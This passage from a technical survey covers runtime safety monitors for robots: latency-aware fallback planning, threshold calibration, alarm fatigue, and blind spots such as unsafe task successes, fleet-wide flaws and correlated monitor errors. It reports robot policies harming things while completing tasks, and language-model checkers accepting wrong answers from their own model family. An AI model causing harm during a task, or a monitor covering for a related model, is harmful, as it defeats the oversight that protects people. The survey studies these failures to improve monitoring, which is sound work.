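To get around the problem, a fast check can call a slow model only when something looks unusual, as in HD-Guard. The robot also needs a safe action to take while the slow model runs. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues combined this two-stage check with a safe fallback in AESOP, a system they tested on a delivery drone (*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, 2024).

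In the fast check, an object detector lists what the camera shows, and a small language model turns this description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. Software compares the embedding with those stored from normal flights and treats the scene as an anomaly if even the closest match is not similar enough.

AESOP's text-based tests used a threshold that about 5% of normal scenes would exceed. At ten checks a second, that would average one false alarm every two seconds. This rate is tolerable because an alarm only starts the slow model, which may let the drone carry on.

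The slow model is a large language model that receives a description of the scene and a list of fallbacks, such as landing in a field or car park. It chooses a fallback or lets the task continue. In a text-based test for an air taxi, GPT-4 chose a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

Meanwhile, the planner has to keep those fallbacks within reach. It uses model predictive control, which plans several seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. AESOP's planner computes the normal route and also a recovery route to each available fallback. If *K* is the longest time that the slow model may take, all the recovery routes must be identical for the first *K* steps:

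*uᵢ*(*t*) = *uⱼ*(*t*) for every pair of fallbacks *i* and *j*, and every step *t* up to *K*.

Here *u* is the motor command. After an anomaly, the drone follows this shared stretch, and the routes separate only once the answer is due. In the simulation, *K* was 1.5 seconds and the drone flew at about 2.5 metres per second. It descended and slowed during the shared stretch, because if it rushed towards the field, it might no longer be able to reach the car park.

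Sinha and colleagues compared three planners in 500 simulated scenarios. AESOP, which accounts for the language model's delay, always reached the fallback that the model had chosen. A planner that kept a fallback available but ignored the delay reached it in 23% of cases, and one that planned a recovery only after detecting the danger did so in 15%. This is strong evidence that a planner should account for a monitor's delay from the start.

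The team also proves that the drone will reach the chosen fallback, provided that a feasible plan exists at the start, the drone moves as its model predicts and the answer arrives within *K*. The proof doesn't cover whether the choice was right. The time limit is the weakest assumption, because queries from the drone's onboard computer took an average of 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4, compared with the 1.5 seconds in the simulation. Engineers can choose a larger *K*, but the drone must then slow down more at every false alarm. The team left the question of what the drone should do if no answer comes in time for future work.

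### Thinking before the alarm

FORTRESS, a later system from the same laboratory, does its slow reasoning before the alarm (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025: *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*). During normal flight, a VLM looks for safe landing places, and the system stores their coordinates. A language model lists broad dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature", and software uses descriptions of safe scenes to set a threshold for each one. The software treats a place as unsafe if its description is closer in meaning to one of the dangers than nearly all the safe descriptions are. In a test on the legged robot ANYmal, this method let the software accept a ladder but reject a person on a ladder.

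Timings from a real drone show this division of labour. Finding landing places took 5.8 seconds, and listing dangers took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. After an alarm, the safety check took 0.011 seconds and planning a route took 1.28 seconds. Ganai and colleagues call this real time, which is fair for a drone that can hover, but a drone moving at 2.5 metres per second would fly another 3.2 metres during the planning alone.

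On recordings from ANYmal, the best version that prepared answers in advance had a balanced accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.64 to 0.87 for large models that judged each scene as it came up. But with two other embedding models, the method scored only 0.73 and 0.66, so its accuracy depends heavily on which embedding model is used. Stored answers can also go out of date. A roof that was empty when the VLM examined it may have people on it by the time the drone needs to land.

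Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, adapted AESOP's approach to a boat. After a fast alert, software draws several paths over open water on the camera image, and a VLM chooses one or tells the boat to hold its position. A human operator can take over at any moment with a joystick. In 40 harbour scenes, VLMs that answered in under ten seconds understood the situation almost as well as slower ones. Ten seconds would be far too slow for a robot arm, but waiting for a person to take control of the boat would take longer. The paper cites experiments on inland vessels suggesting that people would need more than 20 seconds.

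A monitor can also check actions before the robot carries them out. *Pre-VLA* (2026) puts a small network between the policy and the motors to check each action chunk, and the policy can produce a new chunk if the network rejects the first. If the policy finishes its next chunk early, the check can run while the robot is still carrying out the current one, so the robot loses no time. However, the next chunk is then based on an older image.

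### On board or in the cloud

Running the monitor on the robot removes the network delay, but usually requires a smaller model. AESOP's fast check uses an object detector and a small language model, MPNet, which together took 0.053 seconds on the drone's computer. A query to GPT-4 took about 350 times as long. A larger onboard model, Mistral, took 0.32 seconds to MPNet's 0.028, but was better at recognising anomalies in simulated driving, with a balanced accuracy of 0.95 against 0.82 when both received perfect descriptions of the scene. A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second travels 35 centimetres in the extra time. The added accuracy seems worth that delay for a delivery robot on an empty pavement, but not in a crowd.

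Activation probes don't need a second model. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that simple probes on π0.5 detected task failures at least as well as VLM-based monitors, in simulation and on real robots.

Network delay may soon affect the policy as well as its monitor. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* reports that evaluations in 2026 had general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra issue low-level robot commands directly, and that an agent's model may run in the cloud. If the connection fails, a robot whose policy runs in the cloud loses both the policy and any cloud-based monitor. At least the check that can stop the motors should therefore run on board.

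### Which monitor fits which hazard

The times below cover everything that happens before the robot starts to brake or correct its movement, including sensing. The times for the arm and the wheeled robot come from the formulas above, using the same speeds and braking values. The boat's speed and distance are made up for illustration.

| Hazard | Time available | Monitors that can meet it |
|---|---|---|
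| A hand moves towards an arm from 0.5 metres away | 0.2 seconds | Laser scanner or light curtain, safety filter with direct distance readings |
| A person steps out one metre ahead of a wheeled robot | 0.3 seconds | Laser scanner, safety filter, very fast onboard detector |
| A mug starts to slip from a gripper | Less than 0.5 seconds | Touch sensors in the fingertips |
| A robot begins to lower frozen food into hot oil | 0.2 seconds once the movement is visible | A check of the plan before the movement starts; VLM judges are too slow |
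| A pallet appears two metres ahead of a wheeled robot | 1.1 seconds | Laser scanner, onboard image detector, activation probe |
| A drone finds its landing site blocked | 1.5 seconds in AESOP's simulation, longer if the drone can hover | Fast anomaly check with a slow language model behind it |
| A plan includes starting a microwave with a fork inside | Until that step begins, often several seconds | Automaton with written rules, VLM judge |
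| A boat moving at one metre per second approaches a fire 30 metres away | Less than 30 seconds | VLM that chooses among safe paths; a human operator may be too late |

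## How far can an alarm be trusted?

Most monitors raise an alarm when the highest score so far in a run passes a threshold, which an engineer has to choose. Suppose a monitor has scored 20 successful runs and ten failed ones. The highest scores in the successful runs, in order, were

0.08, 0.11, 0.13, 0.15, 0.17, 0.19, 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28, 0.30, 0.33, 0.35, 0.38, 0.41, 0.45, 0.52, 0.61, 0.74,

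and those in the failed runs were

0.25, 0.37, 0.48, 0.57, 0.66, 0.70, 0.78, 0.83, 0.90, 0.95.

| Alarm if the score exceeds | False alarms | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 8 of 20 | 9 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 20 | 7 of 10 |
| 0.61 | 1 of 20 | 6 of 10 |
| 0.74 | 0 of 20 | 4 of 10 |

Raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.74 removes all the false alarms, but the monitor then misses six failures instead of one. No threshold can catch every failure without false alarms, because some failed runs scored lower than some successful ones. Doing so would require a better way of scoring runs.

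### Conformal prediction with 20 runs

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold from successful runs alone. It takes four steps:

1. Record *n* successful runs that played no part in training the monitor, and note the highest score in each. Here *n* = 20.
2. Choose the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, *α*, such as 10%.
3. Calculate *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) and round up. Here 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, so *k* = 19.
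4. Use the *k*th lowest score as the threshold. The 19th is 0.61.

If the next successful run is like the other 20, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 21. It will exceed 0.61 only if it ranks first or second, which has a 2/21 chance, or 9.5%.

For a 5% target, the same rule gives a threshold of 0.74. For 1%, *k* would be 21, but there are only 20 scores, so the monitor could never raise an alarm. A 1% target requires at least 99 successful runs.

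The calculation assumes only exchangeability, which means that the new run is as likely as any of the old ones to land in each place. In practice, the robot, its tasks and its surroundings must be much the same as during calibration. The calculation holds even if the scores have nothing to do with failure. After these four steps, a monitor that produced random numbers would also keep its false-alarm rate below 10%, but it would detect only about 10% of failures.

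The bound therefore does not cover missed failures, but engineers can bound those in the same way if they have examples to calibrate on. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used a simulator and unsafe cases to tune warning systems for drivers and robot grasping. Their method can keep the share of unsafe situations without an alert below *ε* with as few as 1/*ε* examples, which is 20 for a limit of 5%.

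The 9.5% is also an average over all the sets of 20 runs that the engineers might have recorded. If they record runs with unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low. With 20 runs and a 10% target, there is a 39% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%, and a 7% chance that it is above 20%. In the experiments in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022), conformal prediction met its bound on average, but many of the individual failure predictors did not.

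Some scores normally rise during a run, so a constant threshold may be too strict at the end or too lax at the start. Park and colleagues use functional conformal prediction, in which the threshold changes over time. They use one group of successful runs to calculate the average score at each step and the largest deviation from it. The threshold is the average plus a multiple of that deviation, and they use a second group to set the multiple. But a robot working more slowly than usual gets compared with the wrong step. For this reason, *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold.

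### VLA-TuG: a probe trained on what comes before a failure

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TuG, a probe that limits false alarms and missed failures together. A failure counts as detected only if the alarm comes no later than the mistake.

At each policy step, the probe averages the activations from one layer of the VLA, separately for each of the two cameras and for the instruction. A small recurrent network, which keeps information from earlier steps, turns these averages into a score. This takes 0.12 milliseconds on a GPU or 0.94 milliseconds on a CPU, compared with 400 milliseconds for a policy step in the main tests.

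SAFE, the earlier probe, learns from every step of a failed run. VLA-TuG leaves out the steps after the failure, because a probe trained on them may learn to recognise a bowl that has already fallen. VLA-TuG still labels a good early grasp as a sign of failure if the run fails later. Park and colleagues consider this a mistake, but when the team labelled only the last few seconds before the failure, early detection got worse on the main benchmark.

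The dataset contains 3,180 simulated episodes, of which 1,537 failed, and the team recorded 399 runs on a real arm. Gemini, Google's vision-language model, determined the time of each failure from the video. The table reports early detection as a version of AUROC that counts only alarms raised in time and covers false-alarm rates up to 40%. A perfect probe scores 100, and random guessing scores at most about 20.

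| Kept out of training | VLA-TuG | SAFE, recurrent version | SAFE, simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some simulated tasks | 40.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 |
| Some combinations of skill, object and place | 47.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
| A whole skill, such as pushing a button | 39.0 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| One task on the real arm | 25.8 | 25.1 | 20.2 |

Podolinsky and colleagues report a gain of up to 30%, but that figure is for a whole skill, where the area rises from 30.1 to 39.0. On a new task on the real arm, no probe did much better than guessing, and VLA-TuG's small lead disappeared when they moved the failure times one second later.

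VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or the wrong object. On new simulated tasks, the correct type was among its top three choices 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing.

### Testing a threshold against two targets

VLA-TuG sets its threshold with the method of *Learn then Test* (2021). The engineer chooses a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum early-detection rate. The software accepts a candidate threshold only if the calibration results would be very unlikely for a threshold that missed either target.

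For example, suppose the false-alarm target is 15% and a threshold causes three false alarms in 80 successful runs. If the true rate were 15%, three or fewer would occur only 0.13% of the time. VLA-TuG's limit is 0.25%, so the threshold passes. With four false alarms, the probability would be 0.47% and the threshold would fail. The limit is strict because the software tries many thresholds, and the chance of accepting even one bad threshold must stay below 10%. A similar test on the failed runs counts how many had no alarm by the time of the failure.

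If several thresholds pass both tests, the software picks the one that detected the most failures early. If none passes, it returns no threshold.

Podolinsky and colleagues repeated the procedure in 14 experiments, each with a different split of the simulated data. For each false-alarm target, they chose the highest early-detection target that Learn-then-Test could certify in at least half of the experiments. On familiar tasks, both targets held in every certified experiment. The last four columns below show how often the targets held on tasks the probe had not seen.

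| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Experiments certified | False-alarm target held | Early-detection target held | False-alarm target held, constant conformal threshold | False-alarm target held, time-varying conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% | 21% | 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% | 7% | 7% |
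| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 0% | 7% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The paper summarizes these results as the false-alarm target holding in 40–86% of certified experiments, compared with 0–21% for the baselines. The 29% in the last column falls outside both ranges. The comparison also omits the 10% target. Learn-then-Test could not certify that target in any experiment, and the constant conformal threshold met it in half of them.

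Even with these corrections the gap is large, but much of it seems to come from choosing stricter thresholds. With a 20% target, Learn-then-Test had a false-alarm rate of 15.5% on new tasks and detected 37.0% of failures early. The constant conformal threshold with a 10% target had nearly the same results, at 15.6% and 35.3%. An engineer who expects conditions to change could therefore get a similar result with conformal prediction by setting a lower target than they need. The clearer advantage of Learn-then-Test is that it returns no threshold when the data can't support the targets, so the engineer learns of the problem before the robot starts work.

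### When conditions change

In the example with 20 runs, if a dimmer lamp raised every score by 0.25, six of the 20 successful runs would exceed the threshold of 0.61 instead of one. If the lamp lowered every score by 0.25, there would be no false alarms, but the monitor would detect two of the ten failures instead of six. A low false-alarm rate is therefore weak evidence that a monitor still works.

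*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behaviour can also undermine the conformal guarantee. In the VLA-TuG experiments, constant conformal thresholds set for a 30% false-alarm rate produced a rate of 57% on new tasks.

One attempted fix is to include likely changes in the calibration data. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAFECAST* by adding objects to the scene, rewording the instructions and rerunning the policy. They used these runs to train SAFE's probe and set its threshold. The area under the detection curve rose from 0.55 to 0.67 on a real robot arm running the policy π0-FAST, and it also rose in the other three settings.

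This improvement does not always produce a useful alarm. The study also reports F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are genuine. With π0 on the real arm, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but a monitor that raised an alarm in every run would have scored 0.73. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method does not restore the formal guarantee and that changes unlike the added ones may still cause problems.

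Another approach keeps a guarantee as long as the change stays within a known limit. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) estimates the difference between the old and new distributions of scores and widens the safety margin to match. If the two distributions differ by at most five percentage points in the probability of any event, a threshold calibrated for 5% false alarms will produce at most 10%. That limit is hard to know before the robot has worked in the new conditions.

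### Thresholds that adjust themselves

A monitor can also adjust its threshold as the robot works. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, update it after each successful run:

*new threshold* = *old threshold* + 0.05 × (*A* − 0.10),

where *A* is 1 if there was an alarm and 0 if there wasn't. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a successful run without one lowers it by 0.005. The two balance when one successful run in ten has a false alarm.

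In simulation, this kept the overall false-alarm rate between 8% and 9%, though it reached 19–37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. The updates had to exclude failed runs. When the team included failed runs in one set of tasks, correct alarms also raised the threshold, and the detection rate fell from 94% to 29%.

Moving a threshold can't help if failed runs no longer score higher than successful ones. On recordings of real robot arms, a fixed monitor had an AUROC of 0.54 after a switch to another task and policy version. Jadhav and colleagues therefore also retrain the monitor's last layer after every run, which raised the AUROC to 0.66. Before the switch, however, the retrained monitor did worse than the fixed one, with 0.56 against 0.62. The method also needs a correct report of success or failure after each run, and the team has not yet tried it on a robot in operation.

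Many monitors never receive such reports. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) analyses thresholds that adjust after every score, whether or not an alarm was right. If a fault makes the scores rise by *c* per step and the adjustment factor is *η*, the alarm rate rises by only *c*/*η*. With *c* = 0.001 and *η* = 0.05, it goes from 10% to 12% and is still 12% after 500 steps, when the scores have risen by 0.5. Slow wear in a gripper could go unnoticed this way.

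Atarmla proves that this weakness affects any monitor required to tolerate normal drift up to a certain speed. Such a monitor cannot reliably detect a fault that develops at up to twice that speed. If normal drift lowers the score by one unit per step while a fault raises it by two, the score rises by one unit per step, which looks the same as normal upward drift. An operator should therefore track the threshold as well as the alarm rate, because the threshold will move even if the alarm rate doesn't.

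### Why most alarms can be false

Most alarms can be false when failures are rare. If ten of 1,000 runs fail, a monitor that detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successful runs raises nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

Detecting more failures would hardly increase the share of alarms that are correct, which would be 17% even with a detection rate of 100%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% instead would raise the share to 48%. The absence of an alarm is more informative in this example, because only about one in 940 runs without an alarm fails, compared with one in 100 overall.

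Published tests can make alarms look more trustworthy than they are because so many of the test runs fail. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 58–71% of VLA-TuG's alarms should be genuine, depending on the targets, but more than half of the runs in that calculation failed. With a false-alarm rate of 20% and a detection rate of 35%, the minimum share of genuine alarms is 71% if 58% of runs fail, but 1.7% if only 1% fail.

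### What false alarms do to operators

An operator overseeing 50 robots, each doing 20 tasks a day, would receive about 58 alarms a day at the rates in the example, and about nine of them would be genuine. Over an eight-hour shift, that is one alarm every eight minutes.

Hospitals have long had this problem. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. Only 12.9% of the alarms about patients' conditions called for action in intensive care, close to the 15% in the robot example, and only 1.0% did on the general ward. The more needless alarms a patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to a potentially critical alarm.

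This is called alarm fatigue, although the study can't prove that fatigue was the cause. A busy shift could cause both more alarms and slower responses, and the sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for workload.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted 187 audible alarms per intensive-care bed per day. Of 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms that experts checked, 88.8% were false. Even among the 168 genuine alarms for one dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. The paper also describes a patient who died after repeated warnings of a low heart rate that no one on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

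According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, false alarms made drivers less likely to act on collision warnings in some simulator studies but made little difference in others. In the paper's own experiment with false alarms, participants ignored the warnings whether they were fairly reliable or not.

None of these studies involved people who supervise robots. They might respond differently, especially if a camera lets them check an alarm in two seconds. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the usual practice in safety work as setting thresholds very low so that the system misses as little as possible. The hospital results are still a good reason to be wary of this practice, because the extra detections do no good if people stop responding. A low threshold makes more sense for an alarm that only makes the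 robot slow down or start a second check.

### How many safe runs are enough?

A robot's maker may want to claim that serious harm is rare because none has happened so far. The earlier calculation, in which 300 accident-free runs ruled out an accident rate above 1% with 95% confidence, works for any rate *p* and gives the number of runs needed, *n*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

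This is the rule of three, which works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If one harmful run occurs during the test, the 3 becomes about 4.7.

| Claim: harm occurs in fewer than | Runs needed with no harm | Runs needed with one harmful run | Time for 100 robots doing 20 runs a day, with no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 runs | 3,000 | 4,700 | 1.5 days |
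| 1 in 10,000 runs | 30,000 | 47,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 100,000 runs | 300,000 | 470,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 runs | 3,000,000 | 4,700,000 | 4 years |

The same formula applies to a monitor's detection rate, except that only dangerous failures count as trials. To show that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of them, its maker needs 59 such failures, and the monitor must detect every one. If one run in 10,000 is dangerous, collecting 59 would take about 590,000 runs.

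Staging failures is much quicker than waiting for them to happen in ordinary runs. Suppose 30,000 ordinary runs pass without a dangerous situation, and the monitor then detects all of 29 staged ones in time for the robot to avoid harm. The ordinary runs support a rate of dangerous situations below one in 10,000 runs, and the staged ones support a detection rate above 90%. Together they support a rate of harm below one in 100,000 runs, with at least 90% confidence, using a tenth of the ordinary runs needed without staging.

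This shortcut works only if the monitor detects real dangers as reliably as staged ones. Even with its better camera, Huang and colleagues' surgical monitor had a miss rate about nine times as high for natural failures as for staged ones.

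## Which dangers do monitors miss?

Detectors such as SAFE and VLA-TuG learn from runs that people or software have labelled as successes or failures at a task. These labels don't record harm, so a run in which a robot delivers a cup of tea but scalds someone on the way counts as a success.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recorded task failures and safety violations separately in 66 simulated tabletop scenarios with hazards such as hot cookware. The table gives the results for one VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, and adds what a perfect task-failure detector would do in each case.

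| | No safety violation | Safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 42% of runs: no alarm, correctly | 6%: no alarm, danger missed |
| Task failed | 37%: alarm about a harmless failure | 15%: alarm, danger detected |

Such a detector would miss 6 of every 21 unsafe runs, or 29%, and 37 of every 52 alarms would concern harmless failures.

A monitor that detects only task failure can miss a larger share of unsafe behaviour as policies improve. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied eight safety limits to standard simulated tasks. For example, the robot must not press on anything with more than 200 newtons, push a nearby object more than five millimetres or tilt what it is carrying by more than 15 degrees. An older policy, OpenVLA-7B, completed 69.4% of the tabletop runs, while MolmoAct2 completed 97.9%. Both policies broke a limit in about a fifth of their runs. The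 published rates imply that even a perfect detector of task failure would miss 48% of OpenVLA-7B's unsafe runs and 92% of MolmoAct2's, because the robot completed the task in those runs.

Many of these violations would do no harm, since the scenes contained no people and a nudge usually doesn't break an object like a salt shaker. But in about 40% of the unsafe successes on tabletop tasks, the robot either reached a level that the benchmark treats as severe, typically twice the limit, or hit itself with its own arm. The simulator's contact forces may be inaccurate, but Fan and colleagues also found that 4 of 26 successful runs on a small real arm were unsafe.

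Unsafe successes can also distort an alarm threshold set by conformal prediction, which treats successful runs as examples of acceptable behaviour. With a policy like MolmoAct2, three or four of every 20 such runs would include a violation, and the threshold would be set to allow whatever happened in them. Engineers can avoid this by checking calibration runs for safety as well as success.

Some dangers remain after the robot has finished its task. In *SafeStage* (2026), which covers hazards before, during and after a task, robots completed the task but broke a safety requirement in 23.9% of all runs. Two of the more successful policies, Cosmos3 and π0.5, often put the object in the right place but left it in an unsafe or unstable position. A monitor that switches off when the task is complete would miss later accidents, such as a glass rolling off a shelf.

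### Silent failures

Or, who heads STATE16, a company in this field, gives a formal definition of silent failures, in which software permits an action based on a wrong or inadequate estimate. One occurs when

*decision* = "authorize" and (*M* = 0 or *V* = 0).

Here *M* is 1 if the check would also have authorized the action given the true state of the world, and *V* is 1 if the evidence was good enough to act on. The table applies this to the warehouse robot whose outdated map doesn't show a pallet in the aisle.

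| Check | Evidence it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction filter | "Move to the target pallet" | Passes, because the request is harmless |
| Planner | The map | Proposes a shortcut through the aisle |
| Motor controller | The speed command and the map | Passes, because the speed is allowed and the aisle looks clear |
| State check, which this robot lacks | The age of the map and the clearance that sensors can confirm | Would refuse, because the robot needs 0.95 metres to stop and can confirm only 0.8 |

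Both *M* and *V* are 0, so this is a silent failure. If someone had moved the pallet a minute earlier, *M* would be 1, but *V* would still be 0. The definition would also count that run as a silent failure, even though nothing went wrong. This is sensible because a robot that drives on old maps will eventually hit something. It is also practical because software can check a map's age but can never compute *M*, which depends on the true state.

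The definition leaves out dangers that a monitor misses because a rule is absent or mistranslated, since *M* depends on the monitor's own rules. If no rule mentions wet floors, for example, a robot skidding on one does not count as a silent failure.

Bad sensor data can also mislead a monitor that reads a policy's reasoning. *Lost in Fog* (2026) added noise to a driving policy's camera images and tested whether changes in its written explanations revealed that its planned path had gone wrong. Under severe noise, this method detected only 63.3% of the bad paths, because the policy often kept producing coherent explanations. The test also compared each explanation with one produced from the clean image, and a car on the road would not have that image.

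### Facts that no sensor reports

Cameras and force sensors may not show whether a person consented to a robot's action. A care robot can lift a man out of bed with the same grip and force whether he asked for help or has just told his daughter on the phone that he wants to be left alone, in which case the lift is a violation. The sensors may also fail to show the purpose of an action. A robot that takes a bottle of tablets from someone's hand could be preventing an overdose or withholding medicine.

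Fan and colleagues' benchmark limits how far a robot may tilt an object. The limit makes sense when the robot carries a bottle across a kitchen, but not when it has to lay the bottle in a wine rack. They therefore gave each task descriptive tags that determine which limits apply. If one part of a task requires tilting, the tilt limit is off for the whole run, so the benchmark can miss a dangerous tilt before that part.

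A household robot has no such tags unless somebody supplies them. It could ask for permission and store the answer for the monitor to check. But people change their minds, so a stored "yes" can be as out of date as the warehouse map.

### Slow deterioration

Small changes can add up to a danger even when each is too small to trigger an alarm. Suppose a gripper must close within ten millimetres of the centre of a mug's handle. Over several months, the camera mount shifts by four millimetres, a worn joint adds another four millimetres of error, and the finger pads wear down by three. Each change is below a five-millimetre service limit, but if all three act in the same direction, the gripper is off by eleven millimetres and the mug falls.

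The same can happen within a single run. Lyu and colleagues define a safety margin *q*, such as the distance to a hot surface minus the smallest safe distance. A negative *q* is a violation, and a small positive *q* puts the robot in a warning zone. They count the time that the robot spends in either condition:

*exposure* = number of steps with *q* < *ε*,

where *ε* is the upper edge of the warning zone. In one run, a robot lifted a pot successfully. It was too close to something for 62% of the time. It broke the limit on clearance only briefly and never broke the limit on heat, although it was in the warning zone for heat for about 40% of the run. An alarm tied to the limits would have recorded one short violation and missed the long exposure to heat.

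A monitor could raise an alarm when total exposure exceeds a set limit. To detect wear over months, it would also need a fixed reference, such as readings from the week of installation, because a threshold that adjusts itself can adapt to the wear.

### Several robots at once

A group of robots can create a danger even when each robot behaves correctly. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor and each stops to let the other pass. Each robot's monitor reports a stationary robot at a safe distance, but neither monitor detects that the pair is blocking a fire exit.

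In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights in parts of San Francisco (The Next Web, 2026). Waymo's driverless taxis treated the dead lights as four-way stops and asked staff to confirm that they could proceed. Each request was cautious, but so many came at once that they overwhelmed the staff. In a hypothetical example, 500 cars each send a request every ten minutes, for a total of 50 a minute. If ten people can each answer three a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 1,200 after an hour. No monitor inside a single car could detect this backlog, but counting the waiting requests across all cars would reveal it.

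### One flaw in a whole fleet

Robots that run the same software can all fail under the same conditions. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that at least 100 driverless taxis stopped in the middle of roads on 31 March 2026. According to Gioino (2026), some were on elevated roads, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

A shared flaw can also stay hidden in trips that look successful. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The passengers could still reach their destinations, so counting completed trips would not have revealed the flaw. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal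 passes, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that the regulator opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. This doesn't prove that the update failed, since it had been in use for almost a year and the fleet had grown. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 over two other problems. The cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

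Shared flaws are especially hard to find by counting accidents. Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a one in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, there will be one about every ten days, and a 30-day trial has a 95% chance of revealing at least one. If they all have the same trigger, all 1,000 robots will fail on the same day, about once every 27 years on average. The average number of failures is the same, but the trial now has only a 0.3% chance of revealing the problem.

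### Why a second monitor may not help

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangers. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same danger 1% of the time. If they have the same blind spots, adding the second monitor changes nothing and the figure stays at 10%. In general, when both have the miss rate *p*, the chance that both miss is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*),

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. With *p* = 10% and *r* = 0.5, both miss 5.5% of dangers.

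Software engineers learned long ago not to assume that different programs fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written separately from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A recent repetition with 48 programs written by 23 AI models also found substantial shared failures.

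Models that answer questions make similar mistakes too. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance with three wrong options. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

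Buying the two models from different companies may not prevent them from making the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate the problem, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome would make even unrelated forecasters wrong in the same direction.

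For a robot, the most important correlation is between the policy's errors and its monitor's, since the monitor has to detect the policy's mistakes. Many policies and VLM judges start from publicly available VLMs, and *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) shows that policies can inherit weaknesses from them. The nearest evidence on monitors comes from language models that check solutions. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), these models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or from a model in the same family. Across families, checkers accepted more wrong answers from models that were more similar to them. There seems to be no published test of a robot policy and a monitor built on the same base model. An easy test would be to give one policy's failures to two equally good monitors, only one of which shares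 the policy's base model.

Extra monitors also add false alarms. If two independent monitors each raise a false alarm in 5% of good runs, at least one will do so in 9.75% of them. When Agia combined a check on action chunks with a VLM judge in a box-closing task, the pair detected every failure, but the false-alarm rate rose to 13%. Sometimes the extra monitor detects nothing new. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested probes on the activations of two driving models. The probes predicted failures well by themselves, but adding them to a strong monitor that used only the models' outputs did not measurably improve predictions.

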